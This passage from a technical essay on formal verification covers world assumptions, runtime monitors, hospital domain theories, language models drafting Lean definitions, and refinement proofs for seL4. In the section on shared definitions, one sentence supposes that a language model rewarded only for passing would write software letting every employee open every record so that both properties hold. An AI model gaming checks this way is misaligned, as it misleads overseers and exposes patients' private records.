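Fonseca and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for such faults systematically. A distributed system runs on several computers that exchange messages and must stay in agreement even if some fail, which makes it hard to get right by testing. The researchers chose three with machine-checked proofs (IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar), read the code and tested the running systems, and found 16 bugs. Some of the bugs crashed servers, some returned wrong results to clients, and some undermined the verification.

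Eleven of the bugs were in the shim layer, the study's term for the unverified code that connects the verified part to the operating system, the network and the disk. Three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. The researchers found none in the protocols that the proofs covered, although protocol bugs are common in unverified distributed systems.

That is good evidence that the proofs worked, and it agrees with what Paulson reported about seL4. It also suggests where to look for the remaining faults, since most were at the boundary between verified and unverified code, which is a small part of what the proofs assumed. The researchers built a toolkit for testing that boundary, and it could detect 13 of the 16 faults. The numbers come from three research prototypes and include only the bugs the researchers found, so they are weak evidence of how often assumptions fail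 in verified software that companies have used for years.

### Writing assumptions down

An assumption that designers don't write down is hard for anyone else to question. Easterbrook describes a building that unlocks its doors when someone enters a valid password. The requirement is to admit only authorised people, so W has to include the assumptions that those people can remember their passwords and will not share them. Those assumptions may be reasonable in an office, but in a care home for the elderly, residents who cannot remember their passwords share them with one another, and the same software no longer meets the requirement. If the designers have written W down, a care home's manager can read it before buying the system.

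The words in W need as much care as its claims. For each basic term, Jackson wants a *designation*, an informal rule for recognising what the term refers to in the world. For example, "Mother(x, y)" might mean that x is the genetic mother of y. If the rule were only that x is the mother of y, it would be unclear whether stepmothers and adoptive mothers count. He recommends having few basic terms, choosing ones that people can recognise reliably, and defining everything else from them. "Flight" is a poor basic term for an airline's software because it is not obvious whether a cancelled flight counts, or whether two legs flown by different aircraft are one flight or two. Take-offs and landings are much easier to recognise, and Jackson defines a trip as a take-off followed by the same aircraft's next landing.

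Jackson gives the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant as an example of what can happen without explicit designations. A light on the control panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open, because the light actually showed whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that moved the valve. Jackson thinks the mistake was easy to make because nobody had written a designation for "the valve is shut". People can use designations to see what they need to look at, but designations don't supply the theory of how models relate to the world that Smith found missing, and Jackson accepts that every recognition rule will have hard cases.

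Writing all this out is a lot of work for one project, which is one reason to build a domain theory that many projects can share. It also helps to label each assumption by kind. Van Lamsweerde distinguishes laws of nature, hypotheses that are merely expected to hold (such as that nobody uses a handbrake below −50°C), and expectations about what people will do (such as that a driver who wants to start will press the accelerator). Expectations may need written procedures for people to follow, while laws of nature don't, though they can still be stated wrongly.

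### Measuring assumptions

Engineers can measure many of the quantities in W, and the derivation of R tells them how accurate the measurements have to be. In the lift example, the assumption that the car travels exactly 8 inches after the motor stops is certainly false, because no brake is that consistent. But R allows the car to stop up to half an inch from the floor on either side. The motor stops when the car is 8.25 inches below the floor, so R still holds if the car travels any distance between 7.75 and 8.75 inches. The assumption can become:

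```
W3:  motor switched off while car rises  →  car stops after 7.75 to 8.75 more inches
```

This version is weaker and much more likely to be true, and maintenance staff can test it with an empty car and a full one. The proof takes slightly more work because it must cover a range of distances instead of just one.

Measurements describe the world at the time they are taken, but Jackson points out that W has to be true once the machine is installed and running, and that installing it may change the environment in ways that are hard to predict. He mentions traffic patterns and people's habits and skills as notorious cases. A team could measure how drivers behave before introducing an automatic handbrake and find that they behave differently after using it for a year.

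### Monitoring assumptions while the system runs

Another option is to keep checking W after the system is in use. A runtime monitor is a program that compares what a system observes with a formal property and raises an alarm when the observations violate it. People can generate monitors automatically if the property is precise enough. In an industrial case study at NASA, Pressburger, Katis and colleagues wrote requirements for a concept aircraft in FRET (the Formal Requirement Elicitation Tool) and generated runtime monitors. People can monitor assumptions in the same way, provided that the machine can sense what they are about.

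A monitor that receives only wheel pulses cannot detect that the wheels are still while the aircraft is sliding along a runway, because pulses are also absent in the air. It needs a second source of information. The aircraft in Warsaw had one, since its flight recorder shows a radio altitude of zero and a ground speed of 170 knots from the moment the right landing gear touched down. A monitor could have compared the altitude with the state of the left shock absorber and flagged the inconsistency. This might have been useful, because the investigators believed that the crew wrongly thought both landing gears were on the ground.

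Such a monitor would not have been simple to build, though. The recorded altitude was 2 feet both one second before touchdown and five seconds after it, when the right gear had been on the ground for some time. A monitor that reacted to every such reading would raise false alarms, but if it waited for several consistent readings, the aircraft would use up runway.

A monitor also changes what a proof can conclude. In place of W, the proof can use the assumption that W holds as long as there is no alarm:

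```
W′:  no_alarm → W

W′, S  ⊢  no_alarm → R
```

W′ is weaker than W and so easier to believe, but it is still an assumption, now about the monitor and its sensors. The theorem also does not specify what should happen after an alarm. A lift can stop at the next floor and wait for an engineer, but an aircraft at 170 knots with less than two kilometres of runway left has no such option. Its designers need a second requirement for that situation, with its own specification and assumptions. For an AI system acting in an open environment, W may have to model a large part of the world, which makes it harder to decide what to monitor.

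### Weakening assumptions

The last resort is to assume less about the world. A proof from weaker assumptions W covers more situations, but it is usually harder, and sometimes it fails until somebody changes the specification S.

Wayne's *The World and the Machine* applies Jackson's distinction to formal models of software, using a small model of people paying one another by cheque. Every account has to stay at zero or above. Each cheque is a separate process that first checks whether the payer has enough money and then, in a later step, withdraws the money. If the bank handles one cheque at a time, it is easy to prove that no account goes below zero, because the balance was at least the amount of the cheque when the process checked it and has not changed since.

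Now drop the assumption that cheques come one at a time. Someone with 5 in the account writes two cheques for 4. Both processes check the balance before either withdraws anything, both find enough money, and the account ends up at −3. The requirement was never true in general, and the stronger assumption had hidden this. (A model that treated checking and withdrawing as a single step would have hidden it too.)

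One repair is to make each process lock the account before checking the balance and release it after the withdrawal. The proof then needs an invariant about the moments in between:

```
if a cheque has passed its check and the money has not yet been withdrawn,
then that cheque holds the lock on the account and  balance ≥ amount
```

Someone has to show that every step of every process preserves this, including the steps of cheques waiting for the lock. That takes more work than the original proof, but the bank no longer depends on customers writing cheques one at a time.

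Van Lamsweerde observes that people can negotiate or weaken a requirement, but not a fact about the world. If aircraft sometimes aquaplane, a derivation that covers wet runways cannot assume that they don't, and without some other evidence of landing there may be no specification that guarantees the requirement people wanted. They then have to accept a weaker requirement or change the environment, for instance by adding sensors. Easterbrook considers adding them to lifts, where a lift's controller normally detects that someone is waiting only when they press a button. Sensors on each floor could detect people directly and avoid some wasted journeys, but he thinks they might well be too expensive and inaccurate to be worth it.

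## How formalising a domain shortens the theorems

Writing down the facts about a lift or a runway takes a lot of work, and anyone proving several properties of one system would have to repeat most of it for each. *Domain formalisation* means defining the objects, events and laws of a subject once, in logic, so that people can state many properties in the same terms. The resulting *domain theory* consists of definitions, assumptions and lemmas (proved statements that later proofs can use).

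Suppose a hospital wants a proof that nobody outside a patient's care team reads the patient's record. Its software keeps a log of who opened which record. It also has tables that list whose record each one is, when each patient stayed on which ward, and when each employee worked on which ward. Written directly over those tables, the property might look like this:

```
∀ a ∈ access_log:
  a.action = "READ"  →
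  ∃ f ∈ files, s ∈ stays, d ∈ duties:
      f.record_id = a.record_id
    ∧ s.patient_id = f.patient_id
    ∧ s.start ≤ a.time  ∧  (s.end is blank  ∨  a.time < s.end)
    ∧ d.user_id = a.user_id
    ∧ d.ward_id = s.ward_id
    ∧ d.role ∈ {"DOCTOR", "NURSE"}
    ∧ d.start ≤ a.time  ∧  (d.end is blank  ∨  a.time < d.end)
```

In English, whenever someone reads a record, the tables must show that the patient was on a ward at that moment and that the reader was on duty there as a doctor or nurse. A blank end time means the stay or duty has not ended. If the author forgot to allow for blanks in the line about stays, the property would forbid anyone to read the record of a patient still in hospital.

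With a domain theory, the same property takes one line:

```
∀ u, r, t:  reads(u, r, t) → inCareTeam(u, patient(r), t)
```

For every user u, record r and time t, if u reads r at t, then u is in the care team of r's patient at t. The conditions on the tables are now in the definitions, which are partly in English here to save space:

```
reads(u, r, t)       :=  the log has a "READ" entry for u and r at time t
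onWard(p, w, t)      :=  some stay puts patient p on ward w at time t
worksOn(u, w, t)     :=  some duty puts u on ward w at time t as a doctor or nurse
inCareTeam(u, p, t)  :=  ∃ w:  onWard(p, w, t) ∧ worksOn(u, w, t)
```

### Who counts as the care team

A hospital manager's agreement with the one-line property means little until the manager has seen the definition of inCareTeam. If a patient collapses and a doctor from the next ward runs over to help, the software must refuse to open the record for that doctor, who is outside the care team under this definition. The definition also excludes a medical student on the patient's ward, because it counts only doctors and nurses, and a nurse who changed wards at noon but still has to finish the morning's notes.

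The hospital could deal with emergencies in the definition or in the theorem:

```
in the definition:
    inCareTeam(u, p, t)  :=  (∃ w:  onWard(p, w, t) ∧ worksOn(u, w, t))
                             ∨  emergency(u, p, t)

in the theorem:
    reads(u, r, t)  →  inCareTeam(u, patient(r), t)  ∨  emergency(u, patient(r), t)
```

The two versions allow exactly the same behaviour for this property, but they differ for other properties that use the same term. For example, if the software also has to send test results to everyone in the care team, changing the definition would send them to any doctor who had declared an emergency at the time. The theorem that states the exception is longer, but readers can see from it that outsiders sometimes get access. Either way, somebody has to define "emergency". If it means only that the user pressed a button marked "emergency", the theorem guarantees only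 that outsiders press the button before they get access, and they could do that out of curiosity.

Some problems should be fixed in the theorem itself, however "care team" is defined. For example, the property forbids patients from reading their own records, and counting patients as members of their own care team would be an odd way to fix that.

Formalising the domain puts most of these questions in one definition, where doctors and lawyers can argue about them, though it doesn't answer any of them. Twelve properties written over the raw tables might instead encode twelve slightly different answers.

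### Shorter statements

How much reading this saves depends on how many properties share the definitions. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, argues that people who have a machine-checked proof do not need to keep its steps in their heads, only the statement, the definitions and the assumptions. So people have to read the definitions as well as the theorem statements.

As a made-up example, suppose a property takes 40 lines to state over the raw tables and 5 lines with a domain theory, which itself takes 150 lines.

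| Properties | Lines over raw tables | Lines with the domain theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 155 |
| 4 | 160 | 170 |
| 5 | 200 | 175 |
| 12 | 480 | 210 |

With a 150-line domain theory, each property takes 5 lines instead of 40, so the theory reduces the total length only when there are at least five properties (150/35 ≈ 4.3). For a single property, it nearly quadruples the reading, from 40 lines to 155. If the theory took 400 lines, twelve properties would take 460 lines in total, compared with 480 without it.

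Line count is a crude measure, because a line of a definition often needs more thought than a line that uses it. On the other hand, this calculation leaves out the work of checking that all twelve raw properties treat blank end times in the same way.

### Shorter proofs

A new name does not make anything easier to prove. If a proof begins by replacing inCareTeam with its definition, the conditions on stays and duties all come back, and the proof has as much to do as before. Proofs become shorter when the domain theory also supplies lemmas about the term, so that people can use it without looking inside. Here is one, for the original definition without emergencies:

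```
admitted(p, t)       :=  ∃ w:  onWard(p, w, t)

lemma:   inCareTeam(u, p, t)  →  admitted(p, t)
```

To prove it, someone has to open the definition once and point out that the ward it mentions is a ward the patient is on. After that, the lemma and the privacy property together give a new theorem in two steps:

```
reads(u, r, t)  →  admitted(patient(r), t)
```

The lemma implies that nobody can read a record once the patient has gone home. The hospital probably does not want that, since a doctor may have to write to the patient's family doctor that evening. The lemma has saved work and also shown that the definition makes the privacy property too strict.

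Commelin and Topaz (2023), in *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics*, describe how the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which they led, relied heavily on such lemmas. In this project, about a dozen mathematicians and several computer scientists used Lean to check a difficult theorem by Dustin Clausen and Peter Scholze. When the team needed a new concept, they often wrote a placeholder for its definition, stated the lemmas it ought to satisfy, and immediately used those lemmas in other proofs. Those proofs couldn't rely on the details of the definition because there weren't any yet. One of these concepts was Ext, a standard construction in algebra, which the team later had to generalise. Proofs that used only its lemmas should survive a change like that, and Lean reports any that do not.

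Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification*, found a consistent quadratic relationship between the size of a statement and the size of its proof, so a statement twice as large tends to have a proof about four times as large. The data covered 15,018 lemmas from seL4 and a public archive of proofs, according to *Proof Measurement and Estimation*, a page from Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4. In *benchmarking crimes meet formal verification* (2025), microkerneldude uses the result to warn against comparing projects by their ratio of proof to code. seL4's 23 lines of proof for each line of C therefore don't show how much proof a program ten times as large would need.

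Abbreviating a property from 40 lines to 5 leaves its content unchanged, so it does not follow that its proof will be 64 times shorter. Splitting a large statement into lemmas is more promising. If the square law held exactly, a statement of size 10 would need 100 units of proof, while two lemmas of size 5 would need 25 each, plus whatever it takes to combine them. But the law describes a pattern across thousands of lemmas and does not guarantee a saving for any particular one.

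People can also shorten proofs by working on a simplified model and then linking that model to the code with a further proof. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2017) found in *Provably Trustworthy Systems* that seL4's security properties were much easier to prove this way.

### Fewer cases

A domain theory can also reduce the number of situations that a proof has to consider. Suppose a table has one column for whether a patient is admitted, yes or no, and another for the patient's ward, which may be blank. That allows four combinations, including a patient who is admitted to no ward and one who is not admitted but has a ward anyway. A proof over the table has to deal with those two or assume that they never occur. In a language like Lean, people can instead define a type, which fixes the values that a variable can have:

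```
Location  :=  away  |  ward(w)
```

This type has only two cases, and the other two combinations can't be written down. The reduction is larger when several such pairs appear together, since three pairs of columns have 64 combinations and three variables of this type have 8.

But a type like this contains a world assumption, that every admitted patient has a ward. Hospitals sometimes admit a patient who then waits on a trolley in a corridor because no ward has a free bed. The type cannot represent this patient, so a program that copies the table into the theory must either reject the row or record something false.

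Events reduce the cases further. Suppose the software keeps a list for each patient of who may read the record, and checks it before opening the record for anyone. Write mayRead(u, p, t) if u is on p's list at time t. The privacy property follows if this invariant always holds:

```
∀ u, p, t:  mayRead(u, p, t) → inCareTeam(u, p, t)
```

Suppose also that, according to the domain theory, only three kinds of event can change who is in a care team. The software responds to them like this:

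```
admit(p, w):      p's list becomes the doctors and nurses of ward w
transfer(p, v):   p's list becomes the doctors and nurses of ward v
discharge(p):     p's list becomes empty
```

The invariant holds at the start because the hospital and every list are empty. To prove by induction that it always holds, we show that each kind of event preserves it. An admission or a transfer leaves exactly the care team on the list, and a discharge leaves the list empty. These three cases cover any number of patients over any number of years. If a program added the new ward's staff during a transfer without removing the old ward's, the proof of that case would fail.

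Without the events, a proof would have to examine every place in the code that writes to one of the tables. Somebody still has to prove that each of those places carries out one of the three events, but only once for all the properties.

The theory also assumes that it includes every relevant event, which is false because employees change wards. A nurse who moves to another ward at noon leaves the care teams of the old ward's patients, but the theory has no event for this, so nothing updates the lists. The theorem is true only of a hospital where nobody changes wards or finishes a shift. Adding events for these gives every induction more cases, and the proof of the privacy property will then fail until somebody changes the software to update the lists.

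### One invariant for many functions

Programmers already use a small-scale version of this idea. A class, in programming, is a collection of data together with the functions that work on it. A class invariant is a property of the data that holds when the program creates it, and before and after every public function runs. Sun, Agashe and colleagues (2025), in *ClassInvGen*, give an example from Z3, a widely used automatic solver. It concerns a list in which every item points to the next one and the previous one:

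```
for every item e:   e.next.previous = e
```

In a doubly linked list, going forward one item and then back must return you to the item you started from. A function that joins two such lists needs this invariant to hold for both of them, before and after it runs. Because the programmers named the invariant, the function refers to it in four short lines, and the loop that checks it is written only once.

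The main example in *ClassInvGen* is a search tree with three invariants and ten public functions. Writing each invariant at the start and end of every function, and once in the code that creates the tree, would take 63 statements. Lahiri, who co-authored the paper, later wrote that one well-chosen class invariant can replace hundreds of specifications for individual functions. The study did not measure this, but the arithmetic makes it plausible for a large class.

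An invariant replaces only the part of the postconditions that the functions share. An insert function that does nothing to the tree would preserve all three invariants, so the insert function still needs its own postcondition. In the experiments, a tool made small changes to programs, and the invariants caught 118 of the 1,057 changed programs that ordinary tests had missed. Some of the rest may have behaved like the original, and some contained changes that no invariant could detect.

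Finding a good invariant also takes judgement. *ClassInvGen* used the language model GPT-4o to propose 56 invariants for the most complicated Z3 class in the study. One of Z3's main authors judged 11 of them distinct, correct and useful, including two that the developers had already written. Another 16 were correct but useless, and most of the others were repetitions.

### Definitions and axioms

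A domain theory can introduce facts as definitions or as axioms. A definition names something that people could already express, so anyone can replace the name with its meaning, and the definition cannot introduce a contradiction. (Recursive definitions need care. Defining f(n) as f(n) + 1 would imply that 0 = 1, so proof assistants check that a recursive definition makes sense before accepting it.) An axiom is a statement accepted without proof, and axioms can contradict each other.

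Suppose the hospital's theory left inCareTeam undefined and described it by axioms:

```
A1:  ∀ p, t:     ∃ u:  inCareTeam(u, p, t)
A2:  ∀ u, p, t:  ¬ admitted(p, t)  →  ¬ inCareTeam(u, p, t)
A3:  ∃ p, t:     ¬ admitted(p, t)
```

A hospital's formalisation might include three axioms: (A1) every patient has someone in their care team, (A2) nobody is in the care team of a patient who is not admitted, and (A3) at some time, some patient is not admitted. Each looks sensible, and a different person might have added each one, but together they are contradictory. The patient in A3 must have a team member by A1 but cannot have one by A2. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so whatever its software does, the hospital can prove that nobody outside the care team reads a record, and also that everybody does.

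If inCareTeam is defined through wards, people can prove A2 as a lemma. Anyone who tried to prove A1 would get stuck on a patient at home and notice that its author had been thinking only of patients in hospital. This is a good reason to define things and prove facts about them where possible, even when an axiom would be quicker to write. A definition can still be wrong without contradicting anything, like the definition of "prime" that included 1.

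Some facts cannot come from definitions. The privacy property is worth having only if the log has an entry for every read, but someone who reads over a colleague's shoulder leaves no entry. People have to assume that this does not happen, or accept a weaker guarantee. Stating such an assumption as a named condition in the theorem is safer than adding it to the theory as an axiom, because readers can then see what the theorem depends on. If a theory needs several axioms, people can check them by describing a small hospital, with perhaps one ward, one nurse and two patients, and proving that all the axioms are true of it. This would have been impossible for A1, A2 and A3.

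### Bjørner's domain engineering

The Danish computer scientist Dines Bjørner has spent many years arguing that people should describe a domain before they decide what software for it should do. In *Domain Analysis & Description* (2018), he sets out the order of work: engineers have to understand the requirements before they can design software, and they have to understand the domain before they can write the requirements. He expresses the correctness of software as:

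```
D, S ⊨ R
```

Here D is the description of the domain, S is the software and R is the requirements. The symbol ⊨ means that R is true wherever D and S are. The formula closely resembles Jackson's, with D in place of W. Jackson starts with one machine and asks what its surroundings must be like, while Bjørner wants the description of the domain to be independent of any machine. He expects bank associations and university economics departments to write a family of descriptions of banking, which they would also use to teach students and new employees. Each software project would then take the part it needs. If this happened in health care, hundreds of projects could use the same 150 lines, and even a project with only one property to prove might save work.

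Bjørner uses an aircraft to show how much care such descriptions need. He gives separate types to its actual altitude, the altitude its instruments record and the altitude on the display. Software can then detect the error in a formula that compares the displayed altitude directly with the actual one. At Three Mile Island, separate types would have forced anyone writing a formula about the misleading light to say whether it showed the state of the valve or the current in the valve's electromagnet, though they would not have changed the light itself.

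The example also contains an axiom that the displayed values always match the actual ones after conversion. If a sensor freezes and the display keeps showing an old altitude, the axiom is false. In Jackson's terms, this axiom belongs in W, and someone should check it.

Bjørner (2026), in *DOMAIN*, includes the whole health sector among his domains, from family doctors to hospitals. He thinks the properties of such domains are usually simple to state because the domains contain no complex algorithms, at least from a customer's point of view. The care team is simple to state, since its definition takes one line, but deciding which people to include was hard, and the absence of algorithms does not help with that. Bjørner also passes on the computer scientist Peter Naur's advice to begin every project with a document that defines its terms and to update it daily, which a hospital could do without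 any formal logic.

His full method is a much bigger commitment, with 22 stages and an accompanying glossary that had 274 entries in March 2026. A description may also go out of date. Bjørner (2012), in *A Discussion of Possibilities and Problems*, expected "a stable domain description" behind every serious software project. The fact that a patient can't be on two wards at once is stable enough, but the rules about medical students may change every year. It would make sense to keep these two kinds of statement in separate parts of the theory, so that a new rule about students doesn't require changes to the rest.

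### Checking the definitions

A long domain theory is hard to review. Commelin and Topaz note that the main theorem of the Liquid Tensor Experiment depends on several thousand definitions, most of them from Lean's mathematical library. The theorem fits on a few lines and states that certain Ext groups are all zero. The Lean community's *Definitions in the liquid tensor experiment* points out that if the team had defined Ext to be zero in every case, the theorem would have looked the same but been trivially true.

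The team therefore wrote a folder of examples, which are short, machine-checked facts about the definitions that any mathematician in the field would recognise. One of them is:

```
Ext¹(ℤ/nℤ, ℤ/nℤ)  ≅  ℤ/nℤ
```

The right-hand side has n elements, so this Ext group is not zero when n is greater than 1, and a definition that made every Ext group zero would fail. The examples about the real numbers show that Lean's real numbers form an ordered field without gaps, and that any other ordered field without gaps is a copy of them. Together, these facts rule out every wrong definition of the real numbers, provided that Lean's definitions of "ordered field" and "without gaps" are right.

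Commelin and Topaz compare this to concluding that something which looks, swims and quacks like a duck is probably a duck. They accept that this is evidence, not proof. They also think seriously wrong definitions are rare in practice, because honest mathematicians have the real objects in mind while they write. That argument is weaker when a language model writes the definitions.

Succinct, a company that builds cryptographic software, had designed a way to give existing systems the zero-knowledge property, which lets someone prove a claim without revealing the secret behind it. The design depended on 30 pages of mathematics that had not been peer-reviewed. Dalal's account from Succinct, *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, describes using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 to formalise the main theorems in Lean. The models wrote the proofs largely by themselves. The work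 took people one to two times as long as writing the original paper, whereas ten times is common. It also uncovered an error in that paper, which had claimed a slightly stronger form of secrecy for one protocol than the protocol had.

Most of the human effort went into the definitions and theorem statements, which needed dozens of rounds of review. Dalal estimates that a full cryptographic protocol can require people to check a thousand lines of Lean. The models could not come up with a good definition of "interactive protocol", so people designed the main concepts themselves. They also found mistakes that were easy to overlook. The models often put "for every" and "there is" in the wrong order, which in a hospital would be the difference between these two statements:

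```
∀ p  ∃ u:  inCareTeam(u, p, t)      every patient has someone in their care team
∃ u  ∀ p:  inCareTeam(u, p, t)      one person is in every patient's care team
```

The models also defined dishonest participants too weakly, leaving out information that a real attacker would have by that point in the protocol. A theorem that uses this definition guarantees security only against attackers who lack that information.

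Succinct found most of these problems only after it had Claude build a document showing the Lean code next to the English theorems. Dalal now recommends that people write the definitions and statements by hand and leave the proofs to the model. This is one company's report on its own product, but one would expect the problems to be in the definitions, since Lean can reject a bad proof but not a bad definition.

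If a theory took a thousand lines and still shortened each property by 35 lines, it would reduce the total length only if there were at least 29 properties. A single protocol is unlikely to have that many, so most of the benefit would have to come from reusing the definitions of "protocol" and "attacker" for other protocols.

### When a shared definition is wrong

When theorems share a definition, a mistake in it affects all of them. If the definition of an attacker is too weak, every security theorem that uses it is too weak as well, and all the proofs still pass. If each theorem had its own definition, a mistake in one would affect only that theorem.

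Suppose that anyone who defines a care team has a 5% chance of getting it wrong. If twelve properties each use their own definition, and mistakes are independent, there is a 46% chance that at least one property is wrong. If they share one definition, there is a 5% chance that all twelve are wrong. The expected number of wrong properties is 0.6 in both cases. Sharing a definition therefore makes mistakes less likely, but a single mistake affects every property, so properties meant to back each other up no longer do so. The two ways of detecting a landing in Warsaw failed together for a similar reason.

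Sharing reduces the expected number of mistakes only if it also makes each definition more reliable. The usual argument that it does is that people test a definition whenever they use it, and twelve uses give them twelve chances to notice that something is wrong. This works best when the uses pull in different directions. Suppose the hospital also wants everyone in the care team to be able to open the record:

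```
only the team:      reads(u, r, t)                →  inCareTeam(u, patient(r), t)
all of the team:    inCareTeam(u, patient(r), t)  →  canOpen(u, r, t)
```

If someone mistakenly defines inCareTeam to include all employees, "only the team" becomes far too weak and nobody notices. But "all of the team" becomes too strict, so software that correctly keeps outsiders away from records will fail it, and whoever is working on the proof will have to find out why. A definition that is too narrow has the opposite effect, and the mistake usually shows up in "only the team".

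If the software let every employee open every record, it would satisfy both properties, so even checking both would not reveal the mistake. A language model rewarded only for passing, like Tan's, might well write such software.

Repeated use is also poor evidence if all the uses are alike. Sun and colleagues compared their tool with Daikon, an older program that infers invariants from program runs. Daikon wrongly reported that the items in a certain kind of list are always in ascending order, because the tests happened to add them in that order. A separate set of tests did not expose the mistake because it also added items in ascending order. Similarly, a definition of "care team" used only in ordinary wards may be wrong for an emergency department, however many theorems depend on it.

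Correcting one shared definition is easier than correcting twelve separate ones, and the proof assistant will report every proof that no longer works, but it will not report a theorem whose meaning has changed if the proof still works. If the hospital adds medical students to inCareTeam, the line the manager approved last year stays the same but now allows students to read records. Whoever changes a definition therefore has to tell the people who approved the theorems that use it.

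## Proving a property of a simpler model

The seL4 team made its security proofs easier by working on a simplified model of the kernel. Leaving out detail in this way is called *abstraction*. A result about the model carries over to the program through *refinement*, a proved relation in which every behaviour of the detailed system corresponds to one the simpler model allows.

### A queue with four states

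Suppose a program keeps a queue of up to three items, each of them a 32-bit number. Counting the queues with no items, one, two and three, the number of possible states is:

```
1 + 2³² + 2⁶⁴ + 2⁹⁶  ≈  7.9 × 10²⁸
```

A computer that checked a billion states a second would need about 2.5 trillion years to go through them. But if people only want to know that the queue never overflows, the items don't matter. The model can keep the length, n, and drop everything else:

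```
start:   n = 0
put:     if n < 3, n becomes n + 1; otherwise nothing changes
take:    if n > 0, n becomes n − 1; otherwise nothing changes
```

Here n can be any whole number, so the model can represent an overflow. But starting from 0, it reaches only 0, 1, 2 and 3. Two operations in each of these four states make eight cases, and none leads to 4, which proves the property for the model.

To carry this result down to the program, we need a mapping from detailed states to abstract ones. In this example it takes each queue to its length, so [17, 4] and [0, 0] both map to 2. We then have to prove two things:

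```
start:   every state the program can start in maps to a state
         the model can start in

step:    whenever the program can go from state s to state t,
         either the model can go from the image of s to the image of t,
         or the two images are the same
```

The "image" of a state is what it maps to. Adding an item makes the queue one longer whatever the item is, so proving the step condition doesn't require checking 10²⁸ states one by one. If a programmer had written "≤ 3" instead of "< 3", a queue of three items could grow to four. The model has no step from 3 to 4, so the refinement proof would fail there.

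### Why a safety property carries over

If we map each state in any run of the program, the mapped run starts where the model can start, and each step either is one the model can take or changes nothing. So every behaviour of the program, once mapped, is a behaviour of the model. If some run of the program overflowed, its mapped run would reach 4, and we have already proved that no run of the model does. The same argument works for any safety property, as long as we can tell from the abstract state alone whether the bad thing has happened.

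The length does not determine whether items leave in the order they arrived. If 17 enters the queue before 4, 17 should leave first. A program that returned 4 first would also reduce the length from 2 to 1, so it refines the model too, as does a program that replaces every item with zero.

A model that can show the order must keep some information about each item, but much less than 32 bits. If the program only copies items and never acts on their values, two possible values are enough, which gives 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 possible queues. If the real queue ever returned a different number when x was due, we could relabel x as 0 and every other number as 1 throughout that run. The relabelled run would also be possible, because the program never acts on the values, and in it the queue would return 1 when 0 was due. So if the small model has no such run, the real queue never returns items out of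 order.

A model may also allow more behaviours than the program does. In *Using Formal Methods at Work*, Wayne replaces a subsystem for checking messages with a choice between doing the right thing and handling an error. The model then includes every pattern of good and bad messages. A safety property that holds for all of them also holds for the real system, but if it fails for one, somebody has to check whether the real system can produce that pattern.

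Many people who write models never prove refinement. Wayne notes that most specification languages offer no simple way to check code against a model, so a slip such as swapping two arguments is easy to miss. Tolmach and Klaus think a deliberately abstract model can be the right choice for a protocol, but only with an argument connecting it to the implementation, which models of code written by language models tend to lack. For executable models, they suggest an easier check, which is to run the model and the program on the same inputs and compare the results. This finds some mismatches but doesn't prove there are none.

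### What refinement can lose

Refinement does not preserve liveness without extra conditions. Computer Things' *What is a "Specification"?* (2021) gives the example of saving to a database, which might take eleven steps in code, including logging, validating the data and getting a connection. The model has one step, in which the database changes, so the program's other ten steps leave the model's state unchanged.

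Suppose the program waits for ever for a connection. It still refines the model, because its earlier steps satisfied the step condition and waiting changes nothing, but it never saves anything. To carry over the property that every save eventually happens, people also have to prove that the program cannot stop, or repeat hidden steps for ever, while the model still has steps to take. They can often do this by finding a whole number that gets smaller with each hidden step, such as the number of steps left before the write.

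Confidentiality can fail even if the program always finishes. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, give an example with a secret, v2, and a variable that an outsider can read, v1:

```
model:     v1 becomes 0 or 1
program:   if v2 is true, v1 becomes 0; otherwise v1 becomes 1
```

The program is a legal refinement of the model, because v1 always becomes 0 or 1. But anyone who reads v1 can work out the secret, v2. In the model, v1 could become either value whatever v2 was, so reading v1 revealed nothing about v2.

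Each run of the program is harmless alone. Confidentiality is a property of pairs of runs, since an outsider should see the same thing whether the secret is true or false. Refinement lets a program drop some of the model's behaviours, and the leaking program drops different ones depending on the secret's value. One remedy is to remove from the model every choice whose result an outsider can see. If the model requires v1 to become 0, the leaking program no longer refines it.

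### The layers of seL4

The seL4 kernel is the best-known example of refinement at full scale. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, describe three layers, all of which they represented in the proof assistant Isabelle:

| Layer | How it describes the choice of the next program to run | Lines in Isabelle |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | Pick any program that is ready, or stay idle | 4,900 |
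| Executable specification | Search the queues in order of priority | 13,000 |
| C code | Follow and update pointers in memory | 15,000 |

The team proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one. Refinement can be chained, so the C code also refines the abstract specification. They also proved that every call to the kernel finishes, which does not follow from the step condition alone.

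The proof between the two specifications took 110,000 lines and eight person-years, and the proof between the executable specification and the C code took 55,000 lines and less than three person-years. Another nine person-years went into tools and libraries, and the team expected the proof for a similar kernel to take only six in total. About 80% of the effort on the longer proof went into invariants, and the project needed more than 150 of them. Showing that the step condition holds for a real kernel therefore requires knowing a great deal about which states the kernel can reach, even though the condition looks simple.

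Before the team began the C proof in earnest, student projects and work on a version for another processor had revealed 16 defects in the code. The proof revealed 144 more, many of them typing errors or misreadings of the specification. For example, the interrupt hardware returned a specific value when there was no interrupt, but in one place the code checked for a different value.

Klein and colleagues concede that "a cynic might say" their proof shows only that the code has the same bugs as the specification. They answer that the abstract specification is easier to review because it is a third the size of the C code when both are written in the same notation, uses simpler concepts and excludes whole classes of bugs. The team later proved security properties of the specification, which is another way to check whether it describes a kernel that people want.

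The first of these was integrity, which means that a program cannot change data without permission. To state it, the team used an even simpler model that groups the kernel's objects under labels and records which labels may affect which others. One label can cover thousands of objects. The proof, which also covered limits on how programs can gain permissions, took 7.4 person-months. Klein and colleagues estimated that working directly on the code would have taken about ten times as long.

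Proving confidentiality took 40.7 person-months, partly because the abstract specification let the kernel pick any program that was ready. A kernel could leak one program's secret by using it to choose which program ran next, and still refine the specification. The team changed the scheduler to give groups of programs their turns in a fixed order, and wrote a version of the specification without the open choices that programs could observe. Removing those choices and repairing the existing proofs took 18.5 of the 40.7 person-months. Even so, the team estimated that a direct proof about the C would have taken much longer, at least 20 person-years.

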